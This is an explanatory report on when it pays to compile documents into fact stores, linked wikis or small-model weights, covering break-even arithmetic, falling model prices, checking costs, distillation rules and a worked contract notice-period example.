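The comparison with Pro matters only if the questions would otherwise require Pro. These simple questions don't, because Flash always answered them correctly from raw text too. The lower figure of 1,700 applies to material that a cheap model can't interpret by itself, which is the usual reason for compiling.

A cheaper teacher would also lower the break-even point. Wild and colleagues put the cost of having Flash rewrite dialogue as separate facts at $0.00003 per fact. At that price, 69,746 facts would cost about $2 and would break even against Flash after about 1,600 questions. That assumes the cheaper model's facts would be as good, which nobody has tested on these transcripts.

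An office of 20 people who each ask five questions a day would reach 1,700 questions in 17 working days and 24,000 in about a working year. By the end of that year, many of the documents would have changed.

For the office laptop, money hardly matters because both models run on hardware the office already owns. Waiting time matters more. Suppose the small model reads 1,000 tokens a second. It would take about 2 seconds to read 2,200 tokens of claims and 16 seconds to read 16,300 tokens of transcript. If the large model, running slowly on the same machine, reads 500 tokens a second and writes 20, compiling 500 transcripts would take about 45 hours, or several nights. Most offices would accept that trade well before a break-even formula justified it.

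### When the store costs more to read

The best evidence against compiling comes from *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026). Cochran preregistered the predictions and the rules for judging them, although the wiki's run had started 77 minutes before the registration went through. One prediction was that a compiled wiki would be expensive to build but cheap to query, so it would eventually pay for itself.

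Claude Opus 4.7 turned 24 research papers on AI ethics and law, climate science and precision medicine into cross-linked wiki pages. To answer a question, an agent running on the same model listed the pages, opened the ones it selected and submitted an answer, all within 30 turns. The competing RAG system searched once, picked out the five best passages and used Opus 4.7 to answer from them. Both systems answered the same 13 questions.

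Building the wiki took 905 million tokens, compared with 1.4 million for the RAG index. Most of the wiki's tokens were repeat reads of cached text, which the provider bills at about a tenth of the normal rate. After adjusting for that discount, the wiki still cost about 100 times as much as the index. It also took over 100 times as many tokens per document as Wild and colleagues' transcripts did, so "compiling" can describe very different amounts of work.

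The wiki also used more tokens to answer the 13 questions, 1,651,357 compared with 78,093 for RAG, or about 127,000 and 6,000 per question. The denominator of the formula is therefore about −121,000, so each question added to the loss and the wiki could never break even.

The wiki gave better answers to some questions. Two other models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers blind on a scale of 1 to 10. On the four questions that required synthesis across papers, the wiki averaged 9.9 for connecting their findings and RAG averaged 3.3. The wiki also led by 1.6 points on organisation, less than the 2-point threshold Cochran had set. On three questions about single facts, RAG scored slightly higher for sticking to its sources, but the two judges' scores favoured different systems.

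Cochran then tried a simple improvement to RAG. Opus 4.7 split each question into two to five smaller ones, the system searched separately for each, and the model wrote one answer from all the results. The score for connecting papers rose from 3.3 to 9.5, which closed about 94% of the gap with the wiki. This version used 491,000 tokens for the 13 questions, less than a third of the wiki's total, though it took slightly longer.

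Most of the wiki's advantage in synthesis therefore seems to have come from searching more places, which doesn't require compiling. Longer answers may also explain some of it. Answers averaged 385 words with plain RAG, 604 with the improved version and 740 with the wiki, and the scores rose in the same order. There was also no clear evidence that the wiki's citations were more reliable. Two human annotators each found that the cited source supported 78% of RAG's claims. For the wiki, one found 78% and the other 86%.

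The quality scores are only suggestive because they come from 13 questions and one model. The token gap is too large for these limits to matter, but it is specific to having an agent browse the wiki. The agent reads page after page, and each page stays in its context while it reads the next. Cochran mentions a test by Zhang in which the system fetched compiled pages directly and used only a fraction of the context that RAG did. Wild and colleagues also found that the advantage of their claims did not automatically carry over when an agent handled the retrieval.

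In *Knowledge Compounding*, Wen and Ku (2026) report the same overhead for a wiki that grows as it answers questions. Over four questions it used 47,000 tokens, compared with 13,600 for plain retrieval and 305,000 for putting the full documents into the context window. They expect even a full wiki to use more tokens per question than plain retrieval. They argue that this is the wrong comparison because the tokens also build a lasting asset, as mortgage payments do and rent does not. But owning a house saves the owner rent, while consulting the wiki still takes more tokens than retrieving from the original documents. The extra tokens are therefore justified only if the wiki gives better answers or people want to read it themselves.

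A small local model can avoid this problem if its run phase consists of one lookup and a short read. Measuring how much work those steps take on a few dozen documents is worthwhile before compiling thousands.

### Compiling what people ask about most

The formula also works for a single document, with $N=1$ and $R$ counting only the questions that use it. At 6.4 cents per transcript, compiling one document breaks even after about 48 questions compared with the cheap model and about four compared with the more expensive one. Since people ask about some documents far more than others, compiling only the popular ones can save money even when compiling everything would not.

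Suppose an office has 500 documents and expects 10,000 questions, each about one document. Compiling every document costs $32 and saves $13, measured against the cheap model. If 8,000 of the questions are about the same 50 documents, compiling only those costs $3.20 and saves about $10.50. The other 450 documents average four or five questions each, so the system can read them raw.

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, has built its search around this kind of skew. *Building The Intent Engine* (Zhu, Shu and colleagues) describes a system that labels the parts of a search query, such as the product, the brand and any special attributes. For common queries, a large model does this offline, using data on what shoppers bought after the same search. The paper's example is "verdant machine", which sounds like equipment but refers to a brand of smoothie. The system checks the labels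 against the catalogue and stores them so that later searches can look them up.

Only 2% of queries need a model to run live. Instacart sends those to a student, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that it trained on the large model's labels. On a combined measure of precision and recall, the student scored 95.7% and the large model 95.8%. The first version of the student took nearly 700 milliseconds per query on an Nvidia A100 data-centre GPU. Instacart cut this to 300 milliseconds by merging the adapter into the model's weights and moving to the faster H100. In live tests, shoppers with rare queries scrolled 6% less before finding what they wanted.

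Yelp, a review site for local businesses, took a similar approach. In *Search Query Understanding with LLMs*, Trinh, Rokni and Hawksley (2025) used GPT-4 to write examples to train the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The smaller model ran offline over tens of millions of queries, for as little as a hundredth of the cost of using GPT-4 with its long prompt. For one feature, which picks out relevant phrases in reviews, the stored results cover 95% of traffic. For the other 5%, Yelp uses phrases typical of the kind of business. Trinh and colleagues warn that extending coverage further may take a disproportionately high investment for a marginal gain.

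People type the same few words into a search box again and again, so both companies can reuse each stored result as a finished answer. Questions about contracts and minutes vary much more in wording. An office is better off storing facts, which can help answer many differently worded questions, and using its question log to decide which documents to compile first.

Several questions can also be about the same text. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) had a model think about a text before seeing any question. They separated the background in school mathematics problems from the question, then asked the model to draw conclusions from the background that might be useful later. When GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were allowed only a little thinking after seeing the question, this preparation let them reach the same accuracy with about a fifth of the tokens at that stage. When they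 were allowed much more, the unprepared models did slightly better, perhaps because the prepared notes contained a lot that was irrelevant to the question.

With ten questions per background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5. This assumes that a token costs ten times as much while a user is waiting as it does offline, because fast responses need more expensive serving. If offline work is ten times cheaper per token, the top of the break-even formula shrinks tenfold and so does $R^*$, which would reduce Wild and colleagues' 580 questions to 58.

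The preparation helped most when the question was easy to predict from the background. Lin and colleagues measured this by the probability another language model assigned to the question, given the background. In an office, a question about when a contract ends is much easier to predict than one about whether two suppliers use the same subcontractor.

### Falling prices

Compiling requires paying for the teacher model at today's prices to avoid paying for large-model calls later. If prices fall quickly, those later calls would have cost less, so compiling saves less for the same upfront cost.

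*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. For example, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents just under 18 months later (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

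The effect on break-even can be worked out. Let $s$ be the saving per question at today's prices and $q$ the number of questions per year. If prices fall smoothly by a factor of 13 each year, the savings over all future time come to

$$\int_0^\infty qs\cdot 13^{-t}\,dt=\frac{qs}{\ln 13}\approx 0.39\,qs$$

The store's total savings will therefore never exceed what it would save in 0.39 years, or about 20 weeks, at today's prices. To recover $32 against the cheap model, the store would need to answer at least 170 questions a day. With fewer, it would never pay for itself, however long it lasts. Against the more expensive model, 12 questions a day would be enough.

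Prices may not be falling this fast for work of this kind. Roodman tracks the cheapest way to reach a fixed score on tests of mathematics, science and games, and a buyer can get the full benefit only by constantly switching models. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Zhu warns that the choice of benchmarks alone can shift this estimate by 0.49 log points. The price per completed task had stopped falling because newer reasoning models use more tokens, which outweighed the drop in price per token.

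At Zhu's quality-adjusted rate of price decline, all future savings add up to 1.37 years of savings at today's prices. For the office with 100 questions per working day, the store would pay for itself against the cheap model in about 20 months if prices halve each year, but never if they fall 13-fold each year.

Waiting is sometimes better. If the teacher's price is also falling 13-fold a year, compiling a rarely used archive will cost about $2.50 next year, down from $32 today. The case for waiting doesn't apply to documents that people are asking about now, or when the benefit is a faster answer on hardware that won't change.

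### The cost of checking

The $32 covers writing the claims and searching for their quotations, but not the harder check of whether each quotation supports its claim. Each transcript produced about 140 claims, for 69,746 in total. If a second model reads 400 tokens per claim, including the quotation and the model's instructions, checking them all takes about 28 million tokens, slightly more than compiling them did. That would roughly double the break-even point against the strong pipeline, from 580 questions to about 1,200.

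Human checking costs far more. At 30 seconds per claim, a person would need about 580 hours to check them all. At $30 an hour that is over $17,000, which no plausible number of questions would recover. Checking a random sample of 400 claims would take a little over three hours and cost $100. That is affordable but still three times the cost of compiling, and it raises the dollar break-even to about 100,000 questions against the cheap model and 7,200 against the more expensive one. Sampling also only estimates how many claims are wrong, and leaves most of the wrong ones in the store.

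These amounts are assumptions, but they show why leaving out checking can make a break-even figure much too low. Checking also makes updates more expensive, because every changed document produces new claims to check.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

Ordinary training on real text needs no teacher, so distilling knowledge into a student is worthwhile only if it produces a better student for the same amount of computing. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) worked out when it does. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of web text, and measured how well each student predicted text it had not seen.

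They estimate the computing needed as

$$C\approx 3F(N_S)D_S+F(N_T)\left(\delta_1D_S+3\delta_2D_T\right)$$

Here $N_S$ and $N_T$ are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher, and $D_S$ and $D_T$ are the numbers of tokens each trains on. $F(N)$ is the number of operations a model with $N$ parameters needs to process one token, very roughly $2N$, and training takes about three times as many. $\delta_1$ is 1 if the project's compute must include running the teacher over the student's training text, and $\delta_2$ is 1 if it must include training the teacher. Otherwise, each is 0.

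Ordinary training of a student with 1 billion parameters takes about 6 billion operations per token. Running an existing teacher with 7 billion parameters adds 14 billion, for a total of 20 billion. Ordinary training could cover more than three times as much text with the same amount of computation, so the teacher's probabilities have to improve the student more than that extra text would. If the project stores the probabilities and trains ten students on them, the teacher's share falls to 1.4 billion operations per token for each student.

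Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the student's training budget is below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and the teacher already exists or has other uses that justify training it. Training a teacher just to distil one student always produces a worse student than using the whole budget for ordinary training. With enough text and computing power, ordinary training always catches up with distillation.

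Because the threshold rises with the student's size, the smallest students have the least room to benefit. A better teacher doesn't always help either, as He and colleagues' results with a 13-billion-parameter teacher suggest.

Someone adapting a small model today can easily meet the condition about the teacher, because capable open models already exist. The thresholds are less useful, because they come from training models from scratch on general web text. Teaching an existing model the contents of a few hundred contracts is a different task, and a low average prediction error wouldn't show whether the model had learned the contracts' notice periods.

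### What providers allow

The teacher's terms of use can also prohibit a compile plan. KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026), an article from a German trade publication, describes Anthropic's rules as of late November. Customers may not use the company's outputs to train an AI model without prior permission, and the rules explicitly mention model distillation. The commercial terms also forbid using the service to build a competing product or train competing models.

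Under these rules, training a student model or an adapter on Claude's answers needs permission, even if the result is only used internally. The rule doesn't seem to cover having Claude write entries that a small model later looks up, because that involves no training. Training a model on those entries later would need permission, though, and the ban on competing products might still apply if a company sold the entries as part of a rival service.

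Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that AI labs routinely distil their own models. But Anthropic complained that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that, by October, new countermeasures had cut the amount of data such campaigns collect by 90–99%.

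Enforcement could also affect customers who aren't training anything. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, allows the company to limit or end a customer's access on suspicion of a violation. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, also say that breaking the rules can mean losing access. KIberblick describes an anonymous post from 24 November claiming that the poster's company had been given 24 hours to prove it wasn't distilling Claude. The poster said the company trained no models and suspected that its automated tests had triggered the alert. The story is unconfirmed, and Anthropic had not commented publicly by 26 November. Still, a compile run also sends thousands of similar prompts in a short time, so it is sensible to ask the provider first.

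An open-weight teacher avoids the risk of losing access halfway through, provided its licence allows training on its outputs. It also exposes the token probabilities that most distillation methods need, and an office can run it without sending its contracts to anyone.

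## Building a store of facts and answering from it

Each entry in a store has to make sense by itself and give the current version of a fact, even when the source documents still contain older ones. Wild and colleagues describe a procedure intended to meet both requirements. A program splits the sources into passages, the teacher rewrites each passage as self-contained facts, a set of rules determines which version of each fact is current, and the system saves the result for the small model to look up.

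### One fact through every step

Suppose the office has a contract with a haulage firm called Alder Freight, and somebody asks how much notice the office must give to end it. Four documents matter:

- AF-101, the contract, signed in March 2025: "Either party may end this agreement by giving thirty days' written notice."
- AF-114, an amendment signed in January 2026: "In clause 12, 'thirty' becomes 'sixty'."
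- AF-120, an unsigned draft from April 2026: "In clause 12, 'sixty' becomes 'ninety'."
- AF-123, a letter that both firms signed in June 2026: "AF-114 is withdrawn and has no further effect."

The answer is 30 days. A search of the raw text could easily get this wrong, because the letter that determines the answer doesn't mention Alder Freight or notice.

The program first splits the documents into passages and labels each one with its document, revision number and origin. The teacher then rewrites each passage as facts that a reader can understand without the rest of the document, with names in place of pronouns. This takes a capable model because a passage may depend on text elsewhere. The amendment's "'Thirty' becomes 'sixty'" means nothing without clause 12 of the contract, so the teacher needs both texts to write "Amendment AF-114 changes the notice period in the Alder Freight contract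 from 30 to 60 days."

Wild and colleagues tested the rewriting step separately on two kinds of real text, using DeepSeek V4 Flash. The model halved the length of 25 question-and-answer exchanges from Federal Reserve press conferences, and the original text entailed 97.6% of the resulting facts. For 92% of the exchanges, the facts led to the same answers as the original text. On 30 Wikipedia passages, which were already concise, the facts were 3% longer than the originals. The originals entailed all of these facts, which led to the same answers for 96.7% of the passages. Another model made these judgements, and no person has checked them. The press-conference figures also exclude five exchanges for which Flash returned malformed output.

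Each fact then becomes a row with fixed fields, such as subject, property, value and source. All four rows here are about Alder Freight's notice period.

| Source | Value | Revision | State | What the rules do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AF-101 | 30 days | 1 | In force | Keep it |
| AF-114 | 60 days | 2 | In force until revoked | Remove it, because AF-123 revokes it |
| AF-120 | 90 days | 3 | Draft | Ignore it |
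| AF-123 | None | None | Revocation of AF-114 | Apply it to AF-114 |

Wild and colleagues' rules exclude drafts, proposals, rejected versions, test data and anything dated in the future. A revocation removes the document it names. Among the remaining rows, the highest revision is used, and a row from the fact's owner or a regulator takes precedence over an imported copy. If the chosen row records a deletion that has already taken effect, the answer is "unknown". Taking the highest revision without these rules would give 90 days. Excluding the draft gives 60 days, and the answer returns to 30 only when the letter is also applied.

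The system saves one entry: Alder Freight, notice period, 30 days, revision 1, in force, source AF-101, effective March 2025. It should also save the sentence from clause 12 and its place in the contract, as Wild and colleagues do with their transcripts, so a person can check the entry in seconds.

Months later, an employee asks how soon the office could get out of its deal with Alder Freight. The lookup must match this question to an entry about a notice period, although the two share little beyond the supplier's name. If the lookup succeeds, the small model reads one short row and replies that the office must give 30 days' notice under AF-101. The last rule requires the model to cite that row's source and revision, not those of a draft it may also have seen.

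### The same model with raw rows and with compiled entries

Wild and colleagues measured how much difference the settled entry makes. They generated records for 80 made-up entities, with three facts about each (a capital plan, a risk owner and a launch region) and three to five revisions of every fact. They also added drafts, rejected versions, test data, revocations and deletions. They did this with five random seeds and asked six questions each time, for 30 trials.

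In one condition, Flash received the rules and 64 shuffled rows that contained all the information needed to answer. In the other, it received the one compiled entry. An answer counted only if the value, source and revision were all correct. Two larger models also tried three of the questions per seed from the raw rows.

| Model | What it read | Exact answers | Cost per question | Price per million tokens (input / output) |
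|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Compiled entry | 30 of 30 | $0.00010 | $0.14 / $0.28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 64 raw rows | 1 of 30 | $0.00131 | $0.14 / $0.28 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 64 raw rows | 1 of 15 | $0.01086 | $0.95 / $4.00 |
| GLM 5.2 | 64 raw rows | 11 of 15 | $0.01389 | $1.40 / $4.40 |

The compiled entry cut the cost to about one thirteenth and the average wait from 8.9 to 3.1 seconds. In all 29 failures Flash got the value itself wrong, so the strict rule about citations doesn't explain the result. GLM 5.2 did much better from raw rows, but each question cost about 137 times as much as it did when Flash read the entry, and GLM 5.2 still missed four of 15.

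Chance can't explain a gap between 1 and 30, but the test is narrow. The corpus is synthetic, and Wild and colleagues added the drafts and revocations to make the raw rows hard to read. The same six questions also repeat from seed to seed, so the 30 trials show that the result is stable only for those six. Flash had no trouble with either kind of input on the simpler questions that the break-even prices are based on.

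The compiled condition was also very easy, because the model received the right entry, already settled, and only had to copy three fields from it. Nobody tested whether a lookup would have found that entry among hundreds of others. Flash is a hosted model, so a 1-billion-parameter model on a laptop might do worse even at copying.

### Whether ordinary code could do the filtering

The seven rules are simple conditions on labelled fields, so a programmer could apply them in a few lines of code that drop the drafts, remove anything revoked, sort the rest by revision and take the top row. The code would run in milliseconds and make no mistakes as long as the labels were right. Handing 64 unfiltered rows to a language model is therefore a weak baseline.

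Wild and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that real documents don't come with such labels. AF-123 is a sentence in a letter, and a person or model has to read it and record that it revokes AF-114. The researchers agree that code is the right tool for applying the rules once the labels exist, and they plan to add a code-only condition to a later test.

That seems right, and it means the teacher should turn prose into labelled rows and code should decide between them. But the most important step, the labelling, hasn't been tested. The rewriting test checked whether facts matched press conferences and Wikipedia, and the 30 trials started from generated rows. Neither measured how often a teacher labels an unsigned draft as signed, which in this example would make the store answer "90 days" to everyone who asked.

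### Jo's laptop system

Jo built a complete system of this kind on a laptop with an RTX 4060 graphics chip and 8 GB of graphics memory. Offline, a large model read 17 of Jo's own patent specifications and experiment logs. For each piece of knowledge, it wrote a candidate answer and the keywords and alternative names needed to look it up. The system checked each candidate against its source before admitting it to the store.

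When a question arrives, a *router* picks an entry. A *renderer*, which is ordinary code, turns the entry into a line of text, and the small model, MiniCPM5-1B, passes that line on to the user. The large model isn't loaded. In early versions, Jo left it in memory, where it kept contributing to the answers and slowed them down again.

Averaged over five runs, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 took 4,465 milliseconds per answer when it answered directly, compared with 518 milliseconds for the store and the small model. If the small model also chose the entry, the time rose to 756 milliseconds, about a sixth of Qwen3.6's time. A 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model took nearly 7 seconds to answer directly. Gemma, Qwen and a third large model, GLM-4.7-Flash, all produced usable entries offline, so an office could switch teacher models without changing the part that answers questions.

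These comparisons measure speed, not answer quality. The large model could at least attempt a question nobody had prepared for, whereas Jo's store refuses any question whose answer it doesn't contain.

### Finding the right entry

The 518-millisecond runs used keyword matching on a small demonstration store. When Jo expanded the store to 563 entries and tried 1,126 questions, keyword matching found the right entry for only 1.5% of them and returned a wrong one for 49%.

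Jo then switched to BM25, a ranking formula that search engines have used for decades. BM25 scores each entry by the words it shares with the question. Rare words count for more than common ones, so in a store of supplier contracts, "Alder" would count heavily and "notice" very little. Each repeat of a word adds less to the score, and long entries get no advantage from their length. BM25 put the right entry first for 92.8% of the questions and among the top three for 99.4%. It took 2.4 milliseconds, about the same as keyword matching, so the switch shouldn't change the overall response time.

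The gap between the scores of the top two entries also helps detect many of the lookup's mistakes. The median gap was about 0.30 when BM25 chose the right entry and close to zero when it chose the wrong one. Jo therefore sent every question with a gap below 0.05, 12.3% of the total, to a reranker. This raised the share of correctly matched questions to 98.0%, leaving around 23 of the 1,126 questions with the wrong entry instead of around 81.

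These figures are optimistic because Jo generated the questions from distinctive words in the documents. A real employee would ask about "getting out of" a contract when the document says "notice period". Jo reports that colloquial phrasing, synonyms and misspellings made the lookup worse, and that a simple reranker did not consistently fix this. The test also couldn't show much benefit from searching by meaning, since the questions already used the documents' words, and a hybrid router scored exactly the same as BM25.

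One remedy, which Jo suggests as future work, is to have the teacher write several phrasings of the likely question for each entry, including informal ones. This uses a few dozen tokens per entry in the compile phase and adds nothing when the question arrives, apart from a slightly larger index. Extra phrasings wouldn't help with entries that really are alike, such as the financial figures that Rhodes and Kang's small model could not tell apart. For those, the system could search the fixed fields for an exact supplier, property and year.

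### How the packaging changes the answer

Even when given the right entry, a small model may not repeat it correctly. Jo gave MiniCPM5-1B the same answer in three formats, nine times each. The model repeated the answer exactly all nine times when it was on a bare line after a marker. It never did so when the answer was inside quotation marks or in a field in JSON, a common data format that programmers might well choose by default.

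Jo thinks that quotation marks and JSON make the model more likely to interpret, translate or summarise the text. Length mattered less than repetition. The model reproduced an answer of 232 tokens exactly, but it turned one of 236 tokens with repeated wording into a mixture of paraphrase and Chinese translation. At one point it changed "VRAM slack" to "RAM slack", which refers to a different kind of memory. Jo now avoids repetition within each answer and splits any answer longer than about 230 tokens.

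Jo tried only one small model, so the specific formats may not carry over to others. Anybody building a store can easily repeat the test by running a few dozen entries through their own small model in two or three formats and comparing the output with the original automatically.

Jo's renderer produces the correct line before the small model starts, so a simpler safeguard would be to print that line unchanged and use the model only for a sentence around it. For a notice period or a drug dose, this seems better than relying on any packaging.

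Jo's evidence comes from one laptop with one user, and nobody has run the full procedure on thousands of documents. The store's format and the checking method are also secret, so others can test the general design but can't reproduce this system.

### Linked wikis

A store can also consist of longer pages that link to one another. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, made this form popular with *LLM Wiki* (Karpathy, 2026), a short note that he posted in April. It describes three layers. The first is the raw sources, which never change. The second is the wiki, a folder of text files in which a model writes summaries and pages about people, things and ideas. The third is the *schema*, a file of instructions for how the model should organise the pages.

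When a new source arrives, the model reads it, writes a summary and updates every wiki page the source affects, often 10 to 15. To answer a question, the model reads an index with one line per page and opens the pages it needs. It can save a good answer as a new page. From time to time it also checks the wiki for contradictions, outdated statements and pages that nothing links to.

Karpathy offers this as an idea and reports no measurements. He finds that the index works for about 100 sources and a few hundred pages, after which the wiki needs a proper search tool. In the comments, a user called distorx describes a wiki of about 7,500 notes that relies on an index that supports search by both words and meaning. Another commenter worries that a model that keeps rewriting the same pages will gradually remove nuance or turn an early mistake into accepted fact.

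*Retrieval as Reasoning* (Ming, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a wiki of this kind built and tested at Tencent. An agent can search the pages, read them and follow links, making up to 15 calls per question. Links help most when the answer depends on something the question doesn't mention. For example, to work out which of two films has the older director, the agent reads the film pages, follows the links to the directors and compares their dates of birth.

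The wiki beat seven alternatives on three public sets of 500 questions that require such chains. Its scores for word overlap with the correct answers were 2 to 8 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the best competitor's. On AuthTrace, a set of questions about 860 pieces by five Chinese prose writers, the wiki's advantage depended on how many pieces a question required. When a question needed evidence from four or more pieces, the wiki scored 55.4%, the next best system 46.5% and plain keyword retrieval 30.4%. When the answer was in a single piece, the wiki scored 76.0%, keyword retrieval 75.4% and HippoRAG 2, which organises facts as a graph, 78.3%.

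Ming and colleagues say the result is weaker because wiki pages can leave out fine details. A notice period is one such detail, so an office that mostly asks about single facts would gain little from a wiki.

Another problem is that a 1-billion-parameter model can manage only about one search and a short read, and the wiki didn't help under those conditions. Ming and colleagues tested a version in which the agent searched once, read the top pages and had to answer without following any links. Its scores fell by 12 to 14 points, below plain retrieval of raw passages by meaning on all three public sets. On HotpotQA, for example, it scored 72.2 and plain retrieval scored 76.4. The large model GLM-5.1 wrote the pages and did all the browsing in these tests. With a model that large, browsing can also use far more tokens than ordinary retrieval, as Cochran found.

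### What gets lost in summaries

If a wiki is small enough, the system can skip the lookup and put all of it in the small model's context window. *WiCER* (Huerta, 2026) tested this with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a Mac with 24 GB of memory. The model reads the whole wiki once, and the computer saves the model's intermediate results, known as the *key-value cache*. The model then has to process only the few dozen tokens of each question.

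This worked well on 30 carefully edited articles about insurance. Answers averaged 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 4.08 for RAG, and began after 0.9 seconds instead of 6.3. RAG's extra mistakes came mostly from retrieving the wrong passages.

Huerta then moved to less tidy material, with 17 topics that each had 80 documents and 400 questions. The documents are invented, so no model could know the answers from training. Claude Sonnet compiled each topic into a wiki at three target lengths, without seeing the questions.

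| What the small model used | Share of the original length | Average score (1 to 5) | Answers with the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the raw documents | 100% | 3.46 | 17% |
| Wiki, target 75% | 35% | 2.32 | 53% |
| Wiki, target 50% | 12% | 2.25 | 57% |
| Wiki, target 25% | 8% | 2.14 | 60% |
| RAG | Not applicable | 3.63 | 18% |

Every wiki did much worse than the raw documents. Claude cut the text to a fraction of the target length Huerta had set, which removed the facts needed to answer most of the questions. The small model also had trouble with the raw documents. In 557 cases, its answer got the lowest score even though the relevant passage was in its context window, while RAG, with far less text to read, scored 4 or 5 on the same question.

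To fix this, Huerta tests the wiki and compiles it again. The system asks one question per source document, finds the questions with the lowest score, extracts the missing facts from the sources and tells the teacher to keep those facts in the next version. One or two rounds raised the average score from 2.17 to 3.18 and cut the share of questions with the lowest score from 55% to 25%. Each round cost $1 to $2 and took about 50 minutes.

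Huerta's claim that this recovers 80% of the lost quality is probably too generous, because the scores come from the same 80 questions per topic that guided the repairs. Inserting the fact needed to answer a question naturally improves the wiki's score on it, and questions that played no part in the repairs may have gained much less. Adding random passages instead raised the average by only 0.16, but random passages seldom contain the answer to a test question. Even on the questions used to repair them, the wikis stayed below RAG. The method makes more sense with a log of real questions, since people tend to ask the same things again. *Streaming Knowledge Compilation* (2026) extends it to sources that keep changing. It estimates how much each new item is likely to matter and protects the important ones before anybody asks about them.

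Wild and colleagues' teacher rewrote Wikipedia passages as separate facts, with about the same total length, while Huerta's wrote summaries that were about an eighth of the original length when asked for half. A wiki has to be short if all of it must fit in the context window, but a store with a lookup doesn't, because the small model reads only one or two entries at a time and disk space costs almost nothing. The teacher can therefore write down every fact in a document without deciding which ones matter.

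### When an entry contradicts the small model's memory

Most of an office's entries don't conflict with anything in the small model's weights, because no model was trained on documents like the Alder Freight contract. Entries for public facts that have changed may conflict, however. The weights of a model trained on older text may still encode Argentina as football world champions, although Spain won the title in 2026.

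*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) studied conflicts between the prompt and a model's memory in 31 open models with 0.12 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers put a false statement in the prompt, for example that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. Smaller models generally followed the prompt more often, while larger ones relied more on memory. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave the answer in the prompt 76% of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter version did so 49% of the time.

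The models follow the prompt partly because they don't know the answer. The older Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test, so they had no answer of their own that could conflict with the prompt. The reason hardly matters for a model that reads from a store, because it is supposed to follow the entry.

The wording of an entry strongly affects how often a model follows it. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the bare statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models followed the prompt more often. The two Qwen3 models rose to 97% and 96%, but the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3 Instruct rose only from 67% to 71%. A small model is therefore more likely to follow an entry with a sentence or two of context than a bare value, provided the entry is short enough for the model to repeat accurately.

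Surrounding text can reduce the benefit. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens of true statements about other countries' capitals between the false statement and the question, the share of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia's answers that followed the false statement fell from 84% to 52%. A lookup that returns several similar entries along with the right one may have the same effect, which is a reason to give the model only one entry when the lookup's confidence is high.

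Small models also handle "not" badly. When the prompt said that the capital was *not* a certain city, the same Pythia model still preferred that city to the real capital 68% of the time. The 12-billion-parameter version did so 9% of the time. An entry saying that Alder Freight's notice period is no longer 60 days could therefore lead a small model to answer "60 days". It is safer to settle revocations in the compile phase and store only the current value. Pythia trained on less than a hundredth as much text as Qwen3, so newer small models may do better. This is easy to test before relying on a model to handle "not" correctly.

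The wording of the question had the largest effect. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 never gave the remembered capital in the standard question-and-answer format, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. The system should therefore put each user's question into a fixed template, and the builder should test that template with entries that contradict common knowledge.

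*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) found a related weakness in large models when it tested five of them on 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 followed a single statement that contradicted their own knowledge in 99% and 98% of cases. The figures fell to 85% and 84% when the models gave their own answer before seeing the statement, and the models defended well-known facts more often than obscure ones. When told to answer only from the document, they followed it close to 100% of the time. The test didn't include small models, but showing them the entry before they answer and telling them to answer only from it are easy precautions.

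A small model that reliably follows its entries will also follow false ones, as in Fouilhé and colleagues' test, where London was the wrong answer.

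## Training facts into the small model's weights

In the best tests of 2026, a small model trained on a set of documents could answer questions about them without retrieval, about as accurately as a copy that used retrieval but wasn't trained on them. This requires a teacher model to restate the documents until the training text is at least a hundred times as long as the originals.

In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran these tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Their retrieval pipeline was strong, with a reranker that chose the best eight passages for each question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

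| Documents | Model | Weights alone | Retrieval alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Llama | 68.2 | 65.3 | 69.7 |
| Stories | Qwen | 70.1 | 69.2 | 73.6 |
| Patient records | Llama | 71.2 | 70.0 | 80.3 |
| Patient records | Qwen | 76.7 | 73.7 | 82.3 |
| Company filings | Llama | 52.6 | 48.0 | 54.3 |
| Company filings | Qwen | 55.5 | 58.8 | 60.2 |

Only the stories had enough questions (4,609) to make a three-point gap convincing. The patient records had 400 and the filings had 150. Training facts into the weights and retrieving them are therefore best treated as tied, but using both gave the highest score in all six cases.

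### Why a few passes teach little

Training a model on a contract once or twice makes it a little better at continuing the contract's sentences, but doesn't help it much with questions worded differently. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed about 1,000 exposures per fact to reach their full storage capacity, and a contract may state its notice period only once.

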